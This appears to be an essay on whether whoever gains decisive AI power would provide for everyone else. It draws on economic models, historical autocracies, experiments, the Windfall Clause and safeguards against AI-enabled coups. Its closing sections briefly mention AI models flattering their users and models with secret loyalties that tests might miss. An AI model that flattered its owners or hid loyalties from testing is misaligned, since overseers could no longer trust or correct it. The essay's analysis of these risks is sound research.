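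Under the reciprocal rule, a ruler who gets a share s of extra income stops spending when the last unit adds 1/s to national income. In Robinson's model he also counts the danger to himself. Let p be the amount by which one more unit of public spending raises his chance of losing power, and V how much better off he is in power than out of it, discounted because he would lose it later. He now stops when the last unit adds:

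(1 + pV) / s

If a ruler gets half of any extra income and public spending doesn't threaten his hold on power, he stops spending when the last unit adds 2 units of income. If each unit spent also raises his risk of losing power by a tenth of a percentage point, and keeping power is worth 500 to him (V = 500), he stops when the last unit adds 3. He therefore builds fewer roads, even though he still gets half of any extra income.

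A larger stake can therefore make a ruler provide less. It gives him more of the gain from a new road, but also more to lose if he falls from power. Robinson finds that a larger stake is sure to improve policy only while it is too small to make anyone else want to seize power. Park found, with a different model, that looking further ahead can also make a ruler more cautious about development.

Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997, is Robinson's main example. The country had about 90,000 miles of roads at independence but only 6,000 by the late 1970s. Good roads would have helped Mobutu move troops, but he also kept his army weak so that it could not overthrow him. Russia and Austria-Hungary were slow to build railways for similar reasons. By 1850 Russia had 501 kilometres of track, while Britain, a far smaller country, had 9,797.

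Robinson also uses dictators with large personal stakes as evidence against Olson. Rafael Trujillo came to control about 85% of the Dominican economy, but he avoided building roads to the villages. The Somoza family owned about a third of Nicaragua's economy, which grew by only 0.8% a year per person under their rule. The leaders of South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, whose economies grew much faster, had no comparable holdings.

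Robinson chose these few cases because they illustrate his point. The dictators who owned the most had usually seized it from other people, which itself harms growth. Robinson also describes the Somozas as secure for most of their time in power. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear made them neglect the country, unless they were secure because they had neglected it.

Someone with decisive AI power would not have Mobutu's problem, so p would be zero and the ordinary reciprocal rule would apply again. With a robot army that cannot mutiny, the controller would also have no reason to keep the army weak. But by then people might produce so little that the controller still would not build the roads.

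The years before power becomes decisive may be more dangerous. In Robinson's model, natural resources make policy worse because they raise the value of holding power without raising the return on public investment. Income from AI could have the same effect on a larger scale. If it raised V from 500 to 50,000, the ruler in the example would build a road only if it added at least 102 units of income for each unit it cost. An insecure ruler with a large AI income might therefore want people to be poor and badly organised, even while they were still productive.

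### Foreign rivals and people who can leave

A foreign rival can make a ruler more generous to his own people. After the communists won the civil war in mainland China, the governments of South Korea and Taiwan feared that their own peasants might support a communist takeover. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland under a 1949 reform, according to Acemoglu and Robinson, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both stayed undemocratic for decades. Receiving land probably made peasants less likely to revolt, and the government could not easily take it back.

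Mobutu also faced rebels and hostile neighbours, but he did not respond with land reform. Robinson suggests that reform was easier in South Korea and Taiwan because they could distribute land that had belonged to Japanese owners, whereas in many African countries communities owned the land together and the people who threatened the government lived in the cities. A foreign threat seems to help people most when the ruler needs their loyalty and can easily give them something in return.

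A rival can also help by giving people somewhere else to go. If a ruler taxes too heavily, some subjects may move to a country that treats them better, and he loses their taxes. Thompson expects such competition to restrain even superintelligent AIs, as long as people can flee from one to another.

Rulers can respond to emigration by closing the border instead of providing more. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and well trained. The government then built the Berlin Wall because it needed workers. It would have had less reason to stop people from leaving if machines had been doing their jobs. A controller who doesn't need people's labor might be glad to see them go, as some Highland landlords were.

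People who leave also need a country that will take them in. West Germany's growing economy could employ the East Germans who arrived. If AI had replaced workers there too, the East Germans would have had to rely on the West German government's sympathy or its wish to embarrass a rival.

These pressures could still matter a great deal while several countries or companies had powerful AI and none could defeat the others. A government in such a contest might need its people's loyalty to guard against spies and sabotage, even if it did not need them as soldiers. But it might also spend everything it could on AI and weapons, leaving less for the population. Once one actor had decisive AI power, no rival could force it to treat people better, and people could flee only to places it had chosen to leave alone.

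## Would a little goodwill be enough once provision is cheap?

A controller who neither needs people nor fears them might still care about them a little. Many well-off people care about strangers, but they give away only a small part of their income because they want other things more. If AI made a controller thousands of times richer than anyone alive, a small part of that wealth could make everybody comfortable.

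### How far a slight concern would go

Suppose the controller has a total income of W, keeps c and gives x to each of n other people. Economists often assume that doubling a person's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, which means that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. If the controller puts a weight of a on other people's average wellbeing and 1 − a on their own, they want to make this as large as possible:

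(1 − a) ln c + a ln x

The last dollar the controller keeps adds (1 − a)/c to this total. Divided among everybody else, the same dollar would add a/(nx). The controller does best when these are equal, and since c + nx = W, that happens when:

nx = aW

The controller therefore spends a share, a, of their income on other people, however rich the controller is and however many people there are. Suppose the economy is 1,000 times today's size, the controller owns all of it, and a is one-thousandth. The controller then spends as much as today's entire world income, and each person gets today's average of about $14,000 a year. That is more than most people have now, although the average American would be much poorer. To be this generous, the controller needs to care about each stranger only roughly one eight-trillionth as much as they care about themselves.

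The argument that a little goodwill would be enough assumes that what people need does not become more expensive. Suppose the controller wants to spend 0.1% of total income on them, but the land they live on could earn it 1%. Leaving them there would cost ten times what it wants to spend, so they might end up on a tenth of the land. If the economy had spread into space, the same land would be a much smaller share of the economy, and the controller could more easily spare it.

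### When more wealth does not help

The result also depends on the controller's own wants becoming less urgent as they get richer. This is true of food and houses but may not be true of everything. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes someone who collects galaxies, builds ever more shrines to themselves, or wants 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. The desire to settle space might not fade with wealth either, and neither might the desire for weapons in an arms race, where each side wants more than the other.

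For such a controller, each extra dollar is always worth the same amount, b. They maximise:

bc + a ln x

A dollar divided among other people still adds a/(nx), so the controller stops giving when nx = a/b. This condition doesn't depend on the controller's income, W, so the controller spends the same amount on each person however rich the controller becomes.

The opposite is possible too. A controller might run out of things to buy for themselves while still wanting to help more people. They would then keep a fixed amount and give away the rest. The table compares three controllers who would each spend 0.1% of today's world income on other people if they owned today's economy:

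| Size of economy compared with today's | Yearly spending per person if own wants and concern for others both diminish | If own wants never diminish | If concern for others never diminishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14 | $14 | $14 |
| 1,000 | $14,000 | $14 | About $14 million |
| 1,000,000 | $14 million | $14 | About $14 billion |

All three would look equally stingy today, so nobody could tell from what they give now how they would behave with decisive AI power. Even the last column may overstate how well people now alive would do. A controller who wanted as much happiness in the world as possible might spend the money on creating new people or digital minds instead.

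If neither selfish nor altruistic spending has diminishing returns, an actor will spend everything on whichever they value more per dollar. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a ruler with $100 trillion who can spend it on basic needs, on simulated copies of themselves, or on flourishing civilisations that everyone values a little. The ruler spends $400 on basic needs, nothing on the civilisations and the rest on copies.

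A small group in power could be less generous than one person. Suppose each owner gets √c in value from the income c they keep and 0.1√g from the total g that all owners spend on others. A single owner would spend about 1% of the world's income on others. If 100 people divided the same income equally and each decided alone, they would spend about 0.01% in total, because each has less to spare and would rather let the other 99 pay. If they agreed to tax themselves, each dollar a member paid would bring in 99 more, and they would spend half of their income on others. Forethought finds the same ordering for a range of preferences, but not for all. For example, people who always give away a fixed share of their income would give the same total however the wealth was divided.

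None of this helps if the controller puts no weight on other people's welfare. If the weight is negative, so that the controller enjoys their suffering, great wealth also makes it cheap to harm them. A controller may also care about some groups and hate others, and could afford to act on both feelings.

### What people give when it costs them little

Rich countries could help much poorer people at little cost to themselves. In 2024 their official aid was 0.34% of their national income, according to the OECD (2026), a club of mostly rich countries. In 2025 it was 0.26%, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Aid fell by 23% that year, while the donors' economies grew by 1.7%. Of the $174 billion given in 2025, $23 billion was spent on refugees inside the donor countries. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations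 target of 0.7%. In *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), the OECD expects a slightly narrower measure of aid to fall to 0.21% by 2028 and attributes the cuts to policy choices.

A controller who gave away 0.26% of an economy 1,000 times today's would provide about $36,000 a year per person, but the share might not stay the same. Rich countries gave about 0.5% of their income in the early 1960s, when their people were less than a third as rich as they are now. If the share kept halving each time income tripled, a controller 1,000 times richer would give about 0.003%, or less than $500 a year per person. This extrapolation is too long to be very reliable, especially since governments also give aid to win allies, but it shows that how much people receive depends heavily on whether generosity keeps pace with wealth.

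Billionaires give a larger share. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The same share of an economy 1,000 times the size of today's would bring each person about $840,000 a year if the controller divided it evenly. But billionaires don't spread their giving evenly. Much of it goes to universities, hospitals and museums in their own countries, and it often earns them tax relief and public praise. Forethought treats the 6% figure as weak evidence that people who became much richer would not give away a much larger share.

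In a dictator game, a type of laboratory experiment, one player has complete power over how to split a small sum with a stranger. Christoph Engel combined over a hundred studies in *Dictator Games* (2011) and found that people gave away 28% of the money on average, and 36% of people gave nothing.

People give less when they can also take. John List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave two players $5 each and gave one of them another $5 to share. When that player could only give, 71% gave something. Only 35% gave anything when they could also take up to $1 from the other player, and only 10% gave anything when they could take all $5. A controller would be in this last position, able to take everything others have.

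People also give less when they feel they have earned the money and nobody is watching. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Todd Cherry and colleagues had players earn their money by answering test questions and hid their choices even from the experimenters, and about 95% gave nothing. The founder of an AI company might well feel they had earned their fortune too. But the recipients in these games were mostly other students, who would have been fine without the money, so the results may understate how generous people would be to someone in real need.

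### Does secure power make people kinder?

Laboratory experiments with a few dollars at stake can't show what unlimited power would do to someone. AI safety researcher Seth Herd and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it debated this in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one...* (2026). They privately exchanged drafts for about a month, each revising his statement to answer the other's, and published after roughly ten rounds without reaching agreement. Both would prefer that nobody build such powerful AI, or that it follow human morality instead of one person's orders.

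cousin_it expects terrible outcomes. He argues that subjects have usually suffered more the less they could hold their ruler to account, and he cites Leopold II's treatment of the Congolese. A controller would not need to exploit people's labour as Leopold did, but the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour either. Even a controller rich enough to look after some favourite creatures might design new ones that were more pleasing than people.

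A well-meaning controller could also be dangerous. He could force gay people into conversion therapy, or try to remake everyone to fit an ideology. A wise AI adviser might talk him out of it, but cousin_it doubts that rulers want such advisers, and points to the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what the government does. An AI that always agreed with its owner might increasingly convince him that other people matter less than he does. If several rulers competed, those who spent the least on ordinary people would probably win.

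In the fuller version of his reply, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Herd accepts that power has corrupted people but blames the struggle to get and keep it. Kings who lost their thrones risked torture and death for themselves and their families. A controller with a loyal superintelligence would be safe and could have anything they wanted, and Herd thinks most people behave better then. The controller would also have decades or centuries to hear criticism and think about it. He says secure power "purifies", meaning it makes a person's values more consistent, so someone who starts out mostly good should become better.

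Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control. He makes clear that these are guesses. Even 1% is a large risk to take with everybody's future. Herd accepts it because he thinks it would be worse to give many people AI that can invent new weapons, since the most vicious of them might strike first. cousin_it replies that other people's AI would also get better at stopping such attacks.

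Herd uses late Russian serfdom to argue that powerful people are more often greedy than cruel. In his account, sadism was rare. Nobles exploited their serfs for the income, and some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin. Freeing the serfs would have impoverished their owners, and even lightening their burdens would have cost something. He argues that nobles who cared even slightly about their serfs would have treated them well if it had cost nothing.

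He says he knows about this period only from asking two AI models, so his claim that sadism was rare needs better support. Some owners were cruel. In 1768 a Russian court convicted the noblewoman Darya Saltykova of killing 38 of her serfs, after officials had ignored complaints about her for years. Saltykova was rich and had little to gain by killing people who worked for her. Catherine the Great eventually had her imprisoned, but nobody could imprison a controller.

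One reader of Herd's essay objects that it only describes ordinary evil. A person who would ruin someone else's life for a small profit is not good just because they wouldn't do it for nothing. This is a fair judgment of the nobles' character, but Herd's argument can still hold. It requires only that the controller care slightly about others and have wants of their own that can be fully met. The nobles are a poor test of the second condition because they competed with one another for status, so however rich a noble became, he could always find a use for more money.

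Herd claims that most people feel more goodwill than ill will, but a controller could act on both. Someone who wished most people well but wanted revenge on one ethnic group could make the majority rich and still torture the minority. Herd thinks few people could hold a grudge for centuries, but the minority might not survive until the grudge faded.

Herd also blames past disasters on bad information. In 1959 a Soviet party chief in Ryazan promised to triple his region's meat production in a year. He met the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which ruined production afterwards, and then killed himself. An honest superintelligence would have warned Khrushchev. Herd concedes that current AI tends to flatter its users, but expects AI capable of taking over the world to do so only if asked. Rulers will ask for flattery if cousin_it is right about them.

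Nobody has observed a ruler as secure as the one Herd describes. Stalin and Mao did enormous harm when no rival could easily challenge them, though neither was completely secure. Experiments can at least test whether people become more selfish when they have power over others, and the results are mixed.

In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues asked students to write about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool to improve their own chance of winning $100, but the more people took, the faster the pool would run out. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who had written about power, students who cared a lot about being moral took about 5.5, and those who cared less took about 7.5. This fits Herd's idea that power brings out what is already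 there, although remembering a powerful moment is very different from having power.

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave people real power over others' pay. Leaders could pay themselves more by choosing an option that left the group as a whole worse off. In a first experiment with 478 participants, leaders chose that option more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In a second experiment with 240 participants, people who scored as more honest behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. This is the opposite of what Herd predicts, although a laboratory session can hardly settle what would happen over centuries.

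Some evidence supports his view that comfort makes people behave better. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop (2021) put envelopes containing money, addressed to someone else, through the doors of rich and poor households in a Dutch city. Rich households returned more of them, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how badly the poorer households needed money. This suggests that wealth reduces the temptation to keep other people's money but doesn't make people more caring.

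### What goodwill might leave out

Even a kind controller would probably not have the best possible values. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025) that the best futures are a narrow target. He thinks that if humanity survives this century, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best we could achieve. For example, a controller might end poverty and disease but overlook the suffering of digital minds, and nobody could make them reconsider.

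When many people hold power, even a small minority with better values can bargain with the rest. Suppose that one person in a million has the best values. Together, those roughly 8,000 people worldwide could offer a lot in exchange for what they care about. If one randomly chosen person held all the power, the chance that they had the best values would be one in a million. For a group of ten, the chance of including such a person would still be only about one in 100,000. The people who compete for such power are also not a random sample, and Herd agrees that people with malevolent personalities are more common among the powerful.

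This objection is about how good the future could be, which would matter little to someone who is hungry. They might reasonably prefer $14,000 a year from a controller with mediocre values to a small chance of a perfect future. But the controller could provide that income out of goodwill without giving them any say in how they live.

Becoming richer makes it easier for a controller to give people money, but not to give them a say. If the controller wants everyone to follow one religion, letting people choose means giving up exactly what the controller cares about, even if the economy is 1,000 times larger than today's. The same is true for a controller who wants to be admired. Herd accepts that social standing could still matter to someone who had everything else. He thinks the easiest way to win people's approval would be to give them good lives, but notes that the AI could find a way to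 make everyone admire its owner.

He expects most controllers to allow free speech, since controlling people's thoughts is plainly evil. He also suggests that losing their say in government would not make people's lives much worse, because they have little influence in a democracy anyway. Although a single vote rarely decides anything, voters together can remove a government that lets them starve, and cousin_it points out that India's great famines ended with British rule. People under a controller who allowed free speech could complain about a famine but could not remove the person responsible.

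An earlier essay, *The benevolence of the butcher* (2023), takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest rather than his kindness. It considers a closed club of AI owners, like the one in Carvalho's scenario, and concludes that everyone else would depend on the owners' charity. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that citizens of a democracy would not need charity, because they would still control the state, which could tax the owners by force. He doubts that American democracy survives mainly because workers earn about 60% of national income.

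Christiano's reply works as long as the army and police obey elected governments. Once somebody has decisive AI power, an election cannot force them to pay, so the same monthly payment would become a gift. Recipients could not do much if the controller lost interest. If the chance of that were 1% each year, the payments would have a 37% chance of lasting a century. The yearly chance could be higher if Carvalho is right that elites who no longer depend on other people will lose touch with them.

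Goodwill sometimes leads a ruler to give people a say. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan abdicated in favour of his son in 2006, after preparing the country for its first parliamentary elections, although many of his subjects said they would rather he stayed in charge. The new constitution lets parliament and the voters force a king to abdicate. Few absolute rulers have done anything similar without pressure from a revolt or a lost war.

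## Can a ruler be bound to provide before power is secure?

A generous controller could later change its mind, so people would be safer with a credible commitment, which is a promise that the controller will still want to keep when the time comes or that others can enforce. Olson thought an autocrat could never quite make one. An autocrat can overrule every judge, so no court can hold him to his word. Even if he makes a promise sincerely, he may break it once he fears losing power.

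This hurts the autocrat too, since people who don't trust him invest less. He might be richer if somebody could stop him from cheating, so he has a selfish reason to accept limits on his power. A controller whose machines did all the work would not have this reason, because he would no longer need other people to invest.

### How English kings became able to borrow

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how England dealt with the problem of binding a ruler. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 for one year at 10% interest. He paid that year's interest but refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years and did not repay the loan until 1628. Wanting to borrow again gave a king some reason to treat lenders well, but when he might lose a war, and his throne with it, he cared more about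 having money now.

After the revolution of 1688 drove out James II, Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on stricter terms. The king now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament's side had removed two kings in forty years, so William had to take the threat seriously. He also gained from the deal, because Parliament voted him enough money to fight France. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731.

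Economists disagree about how much of this was due to the new rules. Sussman and Yafeh's paper, also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that lenders kept charging Britain a high risk premium for decades after the revolution. Stasavage's *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (2002) argues that giving more people a veto makes promises more believable only if the parties' interests align in the right way. For example, a parliament of landowners who resented paying taxes to repay bondholders might be happy to let the king default.

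In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) thinks that the revolution transformed English government, mainly by making the king depend on Parliament for money. Parliament had granted James most of his revenue for life, but it gave William the customs duties for six months, then for another six. Cox estimates that Parliament could threaten to cut off about 69% of the Crown's income soon after the revolution, compared with 7% under James. Parliament was then willing to vote much higher taxes, and by 1700 tax receipts were three times their average before the revolution.

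Parliament could bind William because he needed its money. It also helped that earlier kings had no standing army, since North and Weingast doubt that Parliament would have beaten a king who had one. A controller with productive machines and a robot army would have both the income and the force that English kings lacked. Anyone who wants to bind a controller in this way has to do it before the controller has both.

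### Why people should bargain early

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that people have bargaining power because leaders cannot have an economy or an army without them. Suppose people demand a tenth of national income every year and threaten to stop working if they don't get it. If they produce 90% of that income, a strike would cost the ruler nine times what they are asking for. Once machines produce 95%, a strike would cost only half as much as the demand, so the ruler could accept the strike.

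Military technology has shifted this balance before. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and economic inequality fell.

People therefore have the most leverage while their work is still necessary, as it was in late 2026. But they also have the least reason to demand anything then, since most can live on their wages. A yearly payment would be the wrong thing to ask for, because the ruler could stop it once a strike no longer mattered. Poor people in nineteenth-century Europe faced the same problem when elites offered them money to prevent a revolution. People need something that will still give them leverage when nobody needs their work, such as control over a resource the ruler can't do without.

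### Insurance among rivals

Olson explains the English settlement as a deal among groups, none of which was strong enough to rule alone after the civil wars. Each accepted a Parliament that included its rivals, and wanted independent courts in case one of those rivals became too powerful.

Contenders for decisive AI power might make a similar deal. Forethought argues that if superintelligence creates enormous wealth, the United States should prefer a guaranteed 80% of it to an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of none. The remaining 20% would add little to what a very rich country could do, whereas getting nothing would be a disaster.

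Suppose five contenders are equally likely to win a total wealth of 100, and each values wealth at its square root. Winning everything is worth 10, so a one-in-five chance of winning is worth 2. If they agree to split the wealth equally, each gets 20, which is worth about 4.5. Each would even prefer a guaranteed wealth of 5, worth about 2.2, to competing.

The deal depends on the contenders not knowing who will win. A contender with more than about a 45% chance would reject an equal split, and one with an 80% chance would want at least 64 of the 100 units. The deal also depends on each extra unit of wealth being worth less to a contender than the one before. A contender who valued the hundredth unit as much as the first would be equally happy with a fifth of the wealth or a one-in-five chance of all of it. Even that contender would gain from a deal if fighting destroyed some of the wealth.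 If it destroyed a quarter, the chance of winning would be worth 15 units, compared with 20 from sharing.

But somebody still has to make the winner share. Once a contender has won, keeping the promise is worth 4.5 and breaking it is worth 10, and everyone can see this in advance. An honest contender who signed alongside four cheats would share if it won and get nothing if it lost. Signing would then be worth only 0.9 to that contender, less than the 2 from having no deal.

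The contenders could try to agree on an enforcer before anyone wins. An AI that enforces a constitution, of the kind Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, might be a judge that the winner could not overrule, though Olson said an autocrat always could. All five would have to put this AI in charge of their forces while they were still roughly equal, and be sure that none of them had secretly changed its instructions. That would be difficult for rivals who distrust each other enough to need an enforcer.

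Even a perfectly enforced deal among the contenders might do nothing for anyone else. The five could give 75 of the 100 to the rest of the world, keep 5 each, and still be better off than if they had competed. But they would be even better off keeping all of it. The English settlement had the same limitation, since Parliament represented people with property and most of the population had no vote.

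Outsiders can join the deal if they affect who wins. Forethought points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make essential parts of the chip supply chain, and that factories take a long time to build. These countries could demand a share in return for cooperating during the early stages of rapid AI progress. Most countries in Africa have nothing comparable to withhold, so their people would depend on the contenders' goodwill.

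### The Windfall Clause

The best-developed proposal for such a promise comes from O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large, meaning roughly 1% of world output or more. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper of the same name, suggest rates that work like income tax brackets. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits from there to 1% of output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. This is what it would owe in total:

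| Company's profits as a share of world output | Share of its profits that it owes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 44% |

Signing the clause would have a low expected cost, because few companies will ever make such profits. The shorter paper considers a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. The promise would cost it the equivalent of about $650 million today, roughly 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. The low expected cost is why the clause is probably legal in the United States, where courts judge a company's gifts by what its directors could expect when they agreed to them.

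A company's signature on a windfall clause is weak evidence that it will comply, because nearly all of the cost comes later, when the company may be powerful enough to refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company might deliberately break the contract, and they concede that the clause probably can't prevent this by itself.

The essay *A windfall clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* warns that the clause could give a company's leaders more reason to race by letting them decide who receives perhaps half of its profits. An independent recipient would avoid this. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a body that would hold the money for all of humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people.

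No major AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause by late 2026. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and promised everything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled it. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company's shares instead. The nonprofit still stands to gain a great deal if OpenAI succeeds, but the company replaced the original promise before making any windfall profits.

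The Windfall Clause only records a promise. It doesn't give the controller a stake in other people's welfare, and the only power it gives those people is the right to sue, which is useful as long as the company has to obey the courts.

### Public ownership

People could instead own part of the AI from the start. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect nearly all income to go to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital if AI can do all essential work. One response is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of that income, for example through a public fund that owns shares in large companies. People would not be allowed to sell their rights, since a few buyers might otherwise end up with most of them.

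A government could also tax the owners and pay everyone a basic income. But the owners would have a reason to lobby for payments that grew more slowly than their profits, whereas income from shares would grow automatically with profits. If all income went to owners, and a public fund owned a tenth of an economy 1,000 times the size of today's, the fund could pay each person about $1.4 million a year.

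Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan in which the state would limit the number of robots and computers, auction permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a citizen's dividend. Companies would find the permit charge harder to avoid than a tax because they would have to pay it before building anything, but they would still own the machines.

These plans were still proposals in September 2026. The nearest existing example is probably Norway's oil fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including shares in large AI companies. The fund makes Norwegians richer when AI companies do well, but it doesn't let them run those companies.

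Public ownership gives people a stake in AI, but it doesn't give whoever controls the AI an interest in their welfare. It could also give people power if their shares came with enough votes to replace a company's managers. But a share is a legal claim, and someone with decisive AI power could ignore it. Growiec and colleagues similarly say that AI itself could make all their policies irrelevant by disregarding human property rights.

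### A personal share of computing power

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also worry that a government could stop handing out money. They suggest giving each person a unique key to a portion of computing power that only that person could activate or lease out. People could then withhold their computing power much as workers can now withhold their labour.

If this worked, it would give people power that did not depend on their skills. It might also give a controller a small stake in keeping them alive, if a dead person's share stayed locked. But it would not give the controller a reason to educate them, because an uneducated person's chips would work just as well.

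People's keys would give them leverage only if the controller could not break the locks or replace the chips. Suppose the keys cover half of all computing power, the total doubles every year and none of the new chips have locks. After five years the keys would cover less than 2%, and a strike would have little effect. Each person's share would also be tiny, so millions of people would have to refuse together, including many who relied on the rent to buy food.

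Hendrycks and colleagues devote only a few sentences to the idea, and no government appears to have tried it. A country that wanted to try it would have to start while it could still make chip owners accept the locks, and apply the rule to every new generation of chips.

### AI that refuses to help

The other proposals try to make a winner share, but AI that refuses to help anyone seize power could prevent anyone from winning. If AI replaced the soldiers and officials who might disobey a would-be dictator, it could refuse illegal orders in their place.

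Some of this already existed in late 2026. In its constitution for Claude models, released in January 2026, Anthropic tells them not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. However, the constitution covers only general-access models, and Anthropic can rewrite it or train a model without it. Forethought therefore also calls for thorough testing, though tests might miss the secret loyalties that could enable a coup. Someone planning a coup could also look for another AI that would obey, so every developer of sufficiently powerful AI would need similar safeguards.

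The tight limits that Parliament kept on William suggest a further safeguard. A government's military AI could stop taking orders unless the legislature renewed its authority every year. A president who wanted to rule without the legislature would then have to disable the safeguard first, which might give others time to respond. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions likewise expire unless lawmakers renew them. Temporary terms can also make an agreement easier to reach. They helped persuade other countries to join Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network.

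AI that refused to help with a coup would give other people power, but it would not make anyone provide for them. It would work best in a country where people could already vote, because they could keep demanding pensions after their work had lost its value and replace a government that stopped paying. In a dictatorship, AI that obeyed the law might protect the dictator.
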